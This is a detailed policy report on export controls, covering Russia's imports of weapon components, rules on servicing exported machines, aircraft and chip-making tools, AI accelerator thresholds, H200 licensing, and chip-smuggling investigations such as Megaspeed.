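Russia's weapons use a small part of what it imports. Investigators documented about 100 components per Shahed, and by one estimate Russia produced at least 4,700 of these drones between January and August 2024. Those drones would contain about 470,000 components, though the true number is higher because crashes destroy some parts. If the components cost an average of $5 each, a price assumed for illustration, the total would be $2.4 million, or $9.4 million at four times the normal price. Both sums are tiny compared with the billions Russia spends on these goods each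 year, so its government can pay the premium if it puts weapons first.

Delay is easiest to see in 2022, when Russia's imports of Common High Priority goods dropped to well under half their earlier level after the invasion and Chinese supplies began to fill the gap only late in the year. Russia may have reduced the effect by buying early. Its tier 1 imports from the Netherlands were about $20 million a month in 2021 but reached $63 million in December 2021. Later delays seem to have been shorter, judging by the voltage converter that took three months to get from factory to battlefield.

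Russia has come closest to being denied goods in tier 1, where supplies from Hong Kong barely replace the lost Dutch deliveries alone. Even in this tier, investigators who take apart Russian weapons still find foreign parts. Ukrainian military intelligence reported that missiles built in 2026 and fired that May contained about 100 components from American, German and Dutch companies, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions*. Ukraine has an interest in publicising such finds, but they are consistent with earlier findings by independent investigators.

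GAO's audit recommended that US agencies set targets for these controls, which would at least let them judge whether a given fall in imports counts as success. Commerce officials told GAO that simpler technology is harder to keep from Russia because more countries can supply it. Hayes proposes stricter end-use controls and more accountability for distributors, which would put the duty to ask questions closer to where goods are diverted.

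Machine tools are the only tier in which Russia has increased its imports since 2022. It now depends on Chinese suppliers for them and paid a premium of nearly 300 percent in 2025. Unlike chips, machine tools need spare parts and skilled repair for years after delivery.

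## Limits on servicing after the sale

A lathe, an airliner or a chip-making machine needs parts, software and skilled work for years after delivery, and often only the maker can supply them. Governments can restrict that supply to gain some influence over machines that were exported lawfully, long before anyone objected to the owner. Their influence depends on which parts of servicing the law covers and how well the owner can keep the machine running without the maker.

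### What counts as servicing

Export control law treats the elements of a repair separately. Suppose a lathe's electronic controller fails. The replacement controller is a good, so shipping it abroad is an export, and the control lists, end-use clauses and Entity List all apply. The repair manual is technology and the updated control program is software, and emailing either abroad is also an export. The technician who fits the controller provides a service, which the ordinary definition of an export doesn't cover, so governments have written separate rules for it.

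The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covers software keys, the codes that let a customer use a program or a machine. The bureau gives a software key the same classification as the program it unlocks, and classifies a hardware key under the matching software entry. Renewing an expired key can therefore need government permission even if the customer already has the program.

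Export rules are usually looser for servicing equipment that was lawfully exported. One American licence exception lets suppliers replace parts one for one, with limits on the destination, and another covers the minimum technology needed to install, operate, check and repair the equipment. A government that wants to cut off servicing must close these exceptions as well as control technicians' work.

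### Three rules for the work itself

Article 8 of the European Union regulation covers technical assistance. Respectus' *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* reproduces the definition, which includes any technical support related to repairs, testing or maintenance. Remote help also counts. University of Liège's *List of potential situations triggering (or not) controls on technical assistance* gives the example of a foreign researcher who works on listed items in an EU laboratory and assists a laboratory at home by videoconference.

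Article 8 applies only to items on the EU control list that are or may be intended for one of the three uses in Article 4, such as making arms in an embargoed country. The duties to apply for a licence or notify the authority are the same as under Article 4. Member states can extend the rule to unlisted items. Article 8 exempts the minimum help needed to install, operate, check or repair an item whose export an authority has licensed.

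The American rule applies to the person who does the work, even if the machine is wholly foreign. It covers "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. Under § 744.6 of the EAR (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*), they need a licence for any contract, service or employment that they know may assist certain work on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The same applies to helping military intelligence bodies in China, Russia and several other countries.

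A third rule, General Prohibition Ten in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, forbids anyone to sell, use, store, finance, transport "or otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. The prohibition applies even if the item is EAR99 and its present use is harmless, and no licence exception is available. The Bureau's enforcement rules also list servicing with such knowledge as an offence.

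### One lathe, three histories

The table covers a hypothetical case in which the most precise lathe from the earlier comparison, with a repeatability of 0.8 micrometres, is now in a Russian factory that makes car parts. The lathe is American-made for the US rules and German-made for Article 8. The table leaves out sanctions on Russia.

| How the lathe got there | Spare part from the United States | US technician's work | EU technician's work under Article 8 |
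|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sale to the factory in 2019 | Needs a licence under the rules since 2022 | Free, unless it supports the weapons or intelligence work in § 744.6 | Minimum repair exempt; other help covered only for a prohibited use |
| Sold through a broker without a licence in 2024 | Barred, if the supplier knows | Barred, if the technician knows | Covered only for a prohibited use |
| Licensed sale to Kazakhstan in 2019, moved to Russia without permission in 2024 | Barred, if the supplier knows | Barred, if the technician knows | Minimum repair arguably still exempt |

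A later rule does not make the 2019 sale unlawful, so General Prohibition Ten does not apply to that lathe. The American technician may repair it with parts already in the factory. The prohibition applies permanently to the broker's lathe, even though it makes the same car parts. Moving the lathe from Kazakhstan without permission has the same result, because the move is an unlicensed reexport.

Whether Article 8 applies depends mainly on the lathe's current use. On its own, it would let a German technician repair a smuggled lathe if the factory really makes only car parts. The EU's Russia sanctions close this gap by banning technical assistance for the prohibited goods themselves, whatever their use, but the gap remains for countries not under such sanctions. EASA's *What does “technical assistance” mean?* quotes the sanctions' definition of the term, which begins with the same words as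 the one in the dual-use regulation.

The maker can often trace a machine's history because it has the serial number and the name of the first buyer. A call from Russia about a lathe sold to Kazakhstan is therefore a red flag in itself. An independent workshop has no such records.

### American engineers in Chinese chip factories

Chip factories depend on servicing more than most factories because their machines must work to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The machines' makers station engineers at large customers to keep them running. On 7 October 2022, BIS extended § 744.6 to this work, alongside its first controls on AI chips.

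Under the rule, US persons needed a licence to ship foreign-made equipment to Chinese factories above certain technical thresholds, or to service it there. For logic chips, ArentFox Schiff's *Prohibited US Person Activities* (2022) gives the threshold as a production process of 16 or 14 nanometres or less, or any "non-planar" design, in which the transistors rise above the surface. Memory chips had separate limits, such as 128 layers for the flash memory used in storage. According to National Law Review, the rule did not cover clerical tasks such as arranging shipment.

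Suppliers reacted within days. ASML, the dominant Dutch maker of lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal reported that two American toolmakers, KLA and Lam Research, had paused support for equipment at the Chinese memory maker YMTC. YMTC survived and later released newer chips with more layers. It is hard to say how much the withdrawal slowed the company, because BIS also put it on the Entity List that December.

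BIS has since narrowed the rule for individuals. According to the eCFR, American engineers no longer need a licence if their employer is based in the United States or in one of the mostly allied countries in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, unless the employer is majority-owned by an entity headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Netherlands and Japan are in these groups, so § 744.6 no longer prevents ASML's American engineers from working in China. The exemption covers only individuals, so American companies themselves remain subject to the rule.

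The rule still applies to an American who works for a Chinese toolmaker, or who freelances for one while also working for a Dutch company. Servicing toolmaking equipment needs a licence only at a plant that makes advanced chips, and BIS generally presumes that it will refuse the application. The control therefore now mostly keeps American expertise away from Chinese employers, and leaves the Dutch government to regulate the servicing of Dutch machines.

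### What the Dutch license

The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. It has required licences for top-end deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines since 2023. In September 2024 it also replaced the United States as the licensing authority for two older DUV models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X that draws on ASML's disclosures.

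Servicing falls under the same system because replacement parts and software updates are exports too. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would probably not renew some of ASML's licences to service machines and supply parts in China when they expired at the end of the year. ASML's service business there continued. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026), drawing on the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, put the servicing revenue at stake at $1 billion to $1.5 billion in October 2026.

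Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese chip factories, more than double the number at the end of 2023. The chipmaker SMIC uses some of them to make AI processors for Huawei. It exposes each wafer several times, and industry insiders put the share of usable chips at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80. Dutch licensing of new machines does not affect machines already sold, which is why some members of the US Congress want to restrict service.

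### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, would press allies to adopt American limits on chip-making equipment, including limits on its servicing. The original draft of the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) defines servicing broadly, covering both in-person and remote work, from installation and repair to software updates, training and sharing good maintenance practice.

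The draft gives officials 150 days to persuade supplier countries to require licences for this work and deny the applications. A single waiver can add up to 90 days. If an ally has not complied by then, the Commerce Department must impose the controls itself. To do so, it would claim authority over any foreign machine containing chips presumed to be made with American technology, which in practice covers nearly all foreign machines.

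The draft covers factories well beyond those in § 744.6. It includes any plant that SMIC, YMTC or Huawei owns or controls, or has ever owned or controlled, whether or not the plant makes advanced chips. It exempts existing factories that foreign companies own and run, unless they have certain ties to the named Chinese companies. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, compares the restrictions to those of the Entity List.

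The Senate version is more cautious. Commerce would have to act only if diplomacy had run its course and more delay would materially harm national security, according to Zhang (2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology as penalties Washington could impose on a company that kept servicing equipment despite such a rule. ASML needs American components and would find it very hard to survive being cut off from American technology. But China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, IO+ reports, so ASML could be punished whichever law it obeyed.

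European governments have objected to the method as much as to the aim. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls together rather than impose them on each other, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*. The Dutch foreign minister told reporters in Beijing on 25 November 2026 that his government wanted the bill stopped.

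By early December 2026 congressional leaders had approved adding the bill to the annual defence package, which was still awaiting final passage. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had softened the servicing provisions, so that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not be banned outright from doing so. The April draft also formally required a licence, but with a policy of refusing every application, so the practical difference will depend on how officials review applications.

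Opponents also doubt that a ban would work as intended. A lithography veteran quoted under a pseudonym by Hindustan Times expects that the machines would pass to a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and learn from their data. ASML would then lose sight of what the factories were doing. Supporters can answer that the first months without ASML's help might still reduce China's output considerably, and that Chinese companies are trying to copy the machines anyway. Both predictions are plausible, but nobody has tested them on a large number of scanners.

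### Western aircraft in Russia

Aviation has been the largest test of servicing limits. In late February 2022 the EU banned exports of aircraft and parts to Russia, along with maintenance, insurance and technical assistance, and gave leasing companies until 28 March to end their contracts. The United States required licences for aircraft parts, and Boeing and Airbus suspended parts supply, maintenance and technical support.

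Russian airlines then had about 980 passenger jets in service, according to data from the aviation analytics company Cirium, published by Reuters. Foreign lessors owned 515 of them. Russia passed a law allowing airlines to put leased aircraft on the Russian register, and most of the foreign-owned jets never went back to their lessors.

BIS applied General Prohibition Ten to these aircraft. In March 2022 it published the registrations of about a hundred that had apparently flown to Russia in breach of the new rules. It warned that refuelling, repairing or supplying parts for any of them could be a violation anywhere in the world, so ground crews in places such as Istanbul or Dubai could no longer claim ignorance.

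Most of the fleet still flies. The head of Russia's aviation agency said in late 2025 that almost 1,100 airline aircraft were in service, about two-thirds of them foreign-made. That count probably covers more types than Cirium's, so the difference between the totals is not evidence that the fleet grew. He expected airlines to retire 109 foreign aircraft by 2030, or 15 percent of the foreign fleet if about 730 are flying, though the agency has a strong incentive to sound confident.

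The airlines found substitutes for the makers' support:

- They bought parts through intermediaries. Reuters found in Russian customs records that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023.
- They took parts from aircraft on the ground. In August 2022 Reuters reported that Aeroflot was stripping several, including a nearly new Airbus A350.
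- They moved repairs to Russian workshops and occasionally abroad. Aeroflot sent an Airbus A330 to Iran in 2023 for work on its landing gear.

The newest engines have been harder to replace. The Russian newspaper Izvestia reported in October 2024 that 34 of the country's 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo aircraft were out of use, many because of problems with their Pratt & Whitney engines. A manufacturing defect in these engines also grounded aircraft in other countries, but airlines there could send the engines to authorised workshops. Parts for the older engines on other Airbus and Boeing models are much easier to smuggle because those engines have a large second-hand market.

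A ban on aircraft maintenance also puts passengers at risk, most of whom had no part in the decision that provoked it, so it is harder to defend than a ban on servicing missile factories. Governments can, however, ease or lift such a ban in exchange for concessions. In September 2025, after Belarus released a group of prisoners, the United States eased its restrictions on Belavia, the Belarusian state airline, allowing it to buy parts and service for its Boeings.

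### How fast machines run down

Servicing bans work slowly, partly because machines do not all need parts at once. Suppose that each year 30 percent of an owner's working machines need a part that only the maker supplies, that the maker stops supplying it, and that a machine without the part stops for good. Of 100 machines, 70 still work after one year, 49 after two and 34 after three. The number left after *t* years is 100 × (1 − *p*)^*t*, where *p* is the share of working machines that fails each year.

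Owners can respond by buying spares in advance, sacrificing one broken machine to repair another (cannibalisation), or finding a local workshop to make or repair the part. The table assumes a stock of 40 spares, one usable part from each cannibalised machine, and a workshop that can deal with half the failures.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 70 | 49 | 34 |
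| 40 spares in stock | 100 | 80 | 56 |
| Cannibalised machines | 85 | 72 | 61 |
| Local repair of half the failures | 85 | 72 | 61 |
| All three together | 100 | 100 | 97 or 98 |

With all three, the workshop halves its yearly demand to 15 parts, and the stock lasts until the third year. Only five machines then lack a part, and cannibalising some of them reduces the loss to two or three machines. A ban that seems severe can therefore take years to have a visible effect. Advance warning weakens the ban further because it gives the owner time to buy spares, and the MATCH Act's 150 days of negotiation would provide such warning.

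Taking parts from broken machines to repair others helps only if the machines fail in different ways. If the same component wears out in all of them, the broken machines can't supply a working copy. The grounded A320neos come close to this case. The model also does not account for precise machines that keep running while their output gets worse. If a lithography scanner drifted out of alignment, the first sign would be fewer usable chips per wafer.

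### Would it work on AI accelerators?

AI accelerators fail fairly often. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a training run on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty chips and another 72 to the chips' high-bandwidth memory.

If each of these 220 faults had ruined a chip, 1.3 percent of the chips would have been lost in 54 days, or about 9 percent in a year. The true rate of permanent failure is probably lower, because some faults clear after a restart. At 9 percent a year with no repairs, 100 accelerators would fall to 91 after one year, 83 after two and 75 after three. By then, newer chips would have made many of them less attractive.

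A cluster also tolerates losses better than a fleet of aircraft does. Accelerators of the same model are interchangeable, so the operator can move the work to the remaining chips or buy a replacement on the black market. Losing a tenth of the chips slows the work by roughly a tenth.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing restricted chips, mainly Nvidia's H100 and A100. One company said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a room for testing them in up to 256 servers. Another repaired up to 200 a month and charged about a tenth of a chip's original price. Nvidia replied that using restricted products without approved support made no technical or economic sense.

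If 9 percent of chips fail each year, those two workshops, at 8,400 repairs a year, could keep up with failures in a stock of about 93,000 chips. That assumes every fault is repairable, and many are not. Replacing a fan or a component on the circuit board is ordinary electronics work, but the processor and its memory are bonded in one package. If the fault is inside that package, a workshop can do little except replace the whole package with a working one from another board.

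Software may also give Nvidia some control over accelerators it has sold. An accelerator needs firmware, which runs on the chip, and drivers, which let the computer operate it. Nvidia signs its firmware, so a workshop cannot simply write its own. But anyone can download many of Nvidia's drivers, and an operator's existing copies keep working after support ends. Losing updates causes problems gradually, as security flaws go unfixed and new AI programs require newer versions.

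Control after the sale would be much stronger if chips stopped working without regular permission from the maker. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, described such a scheme, called "offline licensing", in which a chip would do only a set amount of computing before needing a new signed licence. Relocation locks on machine tools are similar, but a chip would need new licences even if it never moved. Chips already in China have no such lock, and a lock would give every foreign customer, honest or not, a reason to worry about who controls the licences.

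## AI accelerators on and below the list

The strongest AI accelerators are on the US control list, so shipping one to China needs a licence whatever the buyer plans to do with it. Entry 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers servers and other computers that contain them. Catch-all clauses matter for chips just below the thresholds, while end-use assurances matter once a listed chip has been sold, because a chip is much easier to move than a lathe and would still work if someone moved it from Singapore to Shenzhen.

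### How the list measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets usually count the multiplication and the addition separately. An exporter can therefore apply the formula by multiplying the speed on the data sheet by the bit length of the numbers processed.

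Nvidia's H100 does about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832 (989.5 × 16). It does twice as many 8-bit operations, so the TPP comes out the same. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest counts. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for data containing many zeros, which the chip can skip, but those speeds aren't used to calculate TPP.

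The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the parts of the chip made with advanced transistors. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. Without this measure, a buyer could avoid the TPP limit by combining many small, efficient chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote 3A090 with effect from 17 November 2023. A chip falls under the entry if it meets the conditions in any row of this table:

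| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, are exempt unless their total processing performance (TPP) reaches 4,800. Most accelerators below these thresholds fall under 3A991, a lightly controlled entry like the one for the third lathe in the earlier comparison.

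### Chips designed to stay below the line

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s). The links matter because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 without changing their processing power, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

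| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed | October 2022 rule | Since November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | Listed | Listed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | Below | Listed |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | Listed | Listed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | Below | Listed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | Not yet on sale | Below |

Slower links between chips turned out to be a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. BIS had already dropped the link test in its 2023 rule, which put both the A800 and the H800 on the list.

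Nvidia then made the H20, whose TPP is 32 points under the 2,400 threshold. Its performance density is also below 3.2, the level at which it would have been controlled despite its lower TPP. Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, which is higher on the H20 than on the H100, at about 4,000 GB/s against 3,350. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 was good for answering users' questions, though poor for training.

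BIS used an end-use control to close this gap. Its April 2025 notice to Nvidia cited the risk that buyers in China would use the H20 in a supercomputer or divert it to one. The EAR's definition of a supercomputer includes systems that can perform 200,000 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers within about 1,200 cubic metres. An H20 performs about 44 trillion, so about 4,500 of them would be enough, a fairly ordinary number for a large AI data centre. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

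Washington relented that summer and began granting licences for Nvidia's H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025.

License applications for the A800 and H800 face a presumption of denial. The easier policy that BIS adopted in January 2026 for H200s does not help, because it applies only to chips on sale in the United States and ties exports to American sales, and Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China.

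### The H200 and its conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits, with the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set the limits to include these two products. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP and 8,000 GB/s, is well above both limits.

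The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. To qualify, an exporter must supply a set of certifications, most of them familiar from older end-use assurances:

| Condition | Who vouches for it | How BIS can check |
|---|---|---|
| The chips perform as described | The exporter, then an independent laboratory | Tests in the United States on samples from every shipment |
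| Exports do not delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed for them | The exporter | Supply and order data |
| Total TPP exported is at most half the TPP of the same product shipped to American users | The exporter | Shipment data |
| No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no Entity List parties, including by remote access | The exporter, relying on the buyer | Intelligence, and visits if China agrees |
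| The buyer screens remote users, and those from eight countries, including China and Russia, are named | The buyer, through the exporter | The buyer's own records |
| A buyer that rents out the chips does not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users | The buyer, through the exporter | Hardly at all |

The applicant must also describe the buyer's physical security. The volume cap is simple for a single product. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it can send up to 500,000 to China.

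BIS can check the conditions on the chips much better than those on their users. The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale, but the chips' performance was never much in doubt. The promise about remote users matters more and is harder to keep. A cloud company that rents chips by the hour cannot know who next month's customers will be, and a Chinese cloud company would have to list nearly all of its customers, since China is one of the eight countries. BIS therefore has to rely largely on the buyer's screening.

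The testing requirement also means that Nvidia has to bring H200 chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, to the United States before sending them to China. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) notes that a 25 percent tariff that took effect on the same day would presumably apply when they arrive. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the government would take a 25 percent share of these sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the chips are routed through the United States.

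Critics can point out that BIS blocked a chip with a TPP of 2,368 in April 2025, then nine months later made it possible to export the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that staying out of China would help Chinese rivals. Both arguments are about the market, and the conditions do little to answer the military objection unless the assurances about users prove true.

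### What Washington approved and what arrived

Licence data are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that its chairman had used a power in the export control statute to publish the records for Nvidia and AMD. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), companies applied to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,000, about a quarter.

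The approvals allowed Nvidia to send 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD to send 75,000 each to four buyers, two of which were subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the tables, dated 11 May, mark these transactions "Approved, not shipped".

Over 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies now on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to the Chinese military. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, Tencent had been on that list since January 2025, but the Pentagon formally relisted Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June 2026, after the approvals. The list does not itself create a licence requirement. BIS applies its own definition of a military end user, and an exporter can in principle certify that Tencent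 does not meet it.

Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the listed address of New Matrix, a smaller approved buyer northwest of Beijing, was an empty building, and that the managers of the industrial park had no record of the firm. The company may keep its servers elsewhere or may have moved since the review, but a pre-licence check is meant to settle such questions.

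Only a fraction of the approved chips have been delivered. Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August the Chinese government let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent but required most of each company's American allowance to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping these products there, but did not explain why.

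Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the others. At that volume, $2.4 billion comes to $4,000 a chip, far below the price of an H200. AMD's four blocks account for 300,000 of the approvals, which leaves at most 579,000 for Nvidia by May. Nvidia may have received more licences later and may not yet have counted all the chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

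Hong Kong is a convenient place to hold AI accelerators because BIS has treated it as part of China since 2020, so a chip there can qualify for the January policy, and the Chinese government counts Hong Kong as outside the mainland.

### The control by headquarters

In its 2023 rule, BIS extended the licence requirement so that Chinese companies could not avoid it by having chips delivered to subsidiaries abroad. Section 744.23 of the EAR required a licence to send listed chips anywhere outside the United States if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

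In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved the existing licence requirement for the stronger chips in paragraph .a from § 744.23 to § 742.6, as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement. Some exporters then asked whether the older control had lapsed too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, confirmed that the license requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. BIS added that, until further notice, genuine data centre operators otherwise complying with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

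Together with the January policy, this means that BIS will consider an H200 for Alibaba in Hangzhou on its merits, but, oddly, an H200 for an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial. This may be because the January policy was a negotiated exception for China itself, and BIS did not want to have to check on the chips in more places.

The headquarters control also depends on identifying the buyer's real parent company. Suppose two companies in Malaysia each order 1,000 H100s. The first is a subsidiary of a Shenzhen firm, so the seller needs a licence. The second belongs to a Singaporean holding company with no corporate parent, so the headquarters control does not apply, even if Chinese customers use every chip or a Chinese investor lent the money to buy them. The seller needs a licence for that order only if another control applies or if it knows that the chips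 will be sent on to China. The November 2026 rule on remote access added a licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-known case of suspected diversion. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), citing the company's business filings, reports that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024 and its revenue from zero to $294 million. Its registered owner is Swiftdata, a Singaporean company founded in October 2023. From these details, Megaspeed looks like the second Malaysian buyer, and several of BIS's red flags for advanced chips would apply to it.

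On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments commented, unusually, on the open Megaspeed case. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police conducted an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed and did not identify the chips or rules involved.

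*The New York Times* reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. If so, it is unclear why Commerce allowed shipments to a company it was already investigating.

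Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer. In a December 2025 statement, quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months and found no evidence of violations. Nvidia has said that the claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked" in 2025. An inspection can establish that chips were present on the day, but it provides little evidence about chips that had passed through earlier or were at another site. The Justice Department took up the case after the American inspection, so that inspection evidently did not settle the matter.

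Singapore is conducting its own inquiry into false declarations. Its government does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so sending a chip from Singapore to China through Malaysia breaks Singaporean law only if somebody lies in the process. Singaporean prosecutors have charged Li Ming, a Chinese citizen described as close to Alice Huang, over alleged false statements to the server maker Super Micro about who was buying its equipment and where it was going. Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia* notes that the charges do not mention Megaspeed, and Super Micro says Megaspeed was never its customer.

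American prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not a suspect. On 1 December 2026 Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. The test in the EAR is broader than belief, since awareness of a high probability of diversion is enough.

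### How many chips are smuggled

In one of the cases to reach court, Hao Global, a Houston-area company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping documents to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments from China. The method needed no technical skill because a buyer inside the United States can order chips without an export licence. The offence begins when the goods leave the country.

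The Justice Department reports 17 defendants in six investigations of alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five prosecutions with a similar pattern of legitimate-looking companies, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods.

Court cases are a poor guide to the total number of smuggled chips because they cover only people who were caught. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on press reports, resellers' advertisements and what is known about Chinese data centres, and each of these sources can lead to double counting or omit chips altogether.

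Estimates for Megaspeed alone are just as uncertain. An October 2025 investigation valued the chips Megaspeed allegedly moved to China at about $2 billion. A later report, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, gives a figure of 240,000 chips. If the $7.5 billion in that headline is the value of those 240,000 chips, they cost about $31,000 each, and $2 billion would buy only about 64,000 at that price. According to The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026), Reuters found $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, but a contract does not prove that the hardware arrived or was later shipped elsewhere.

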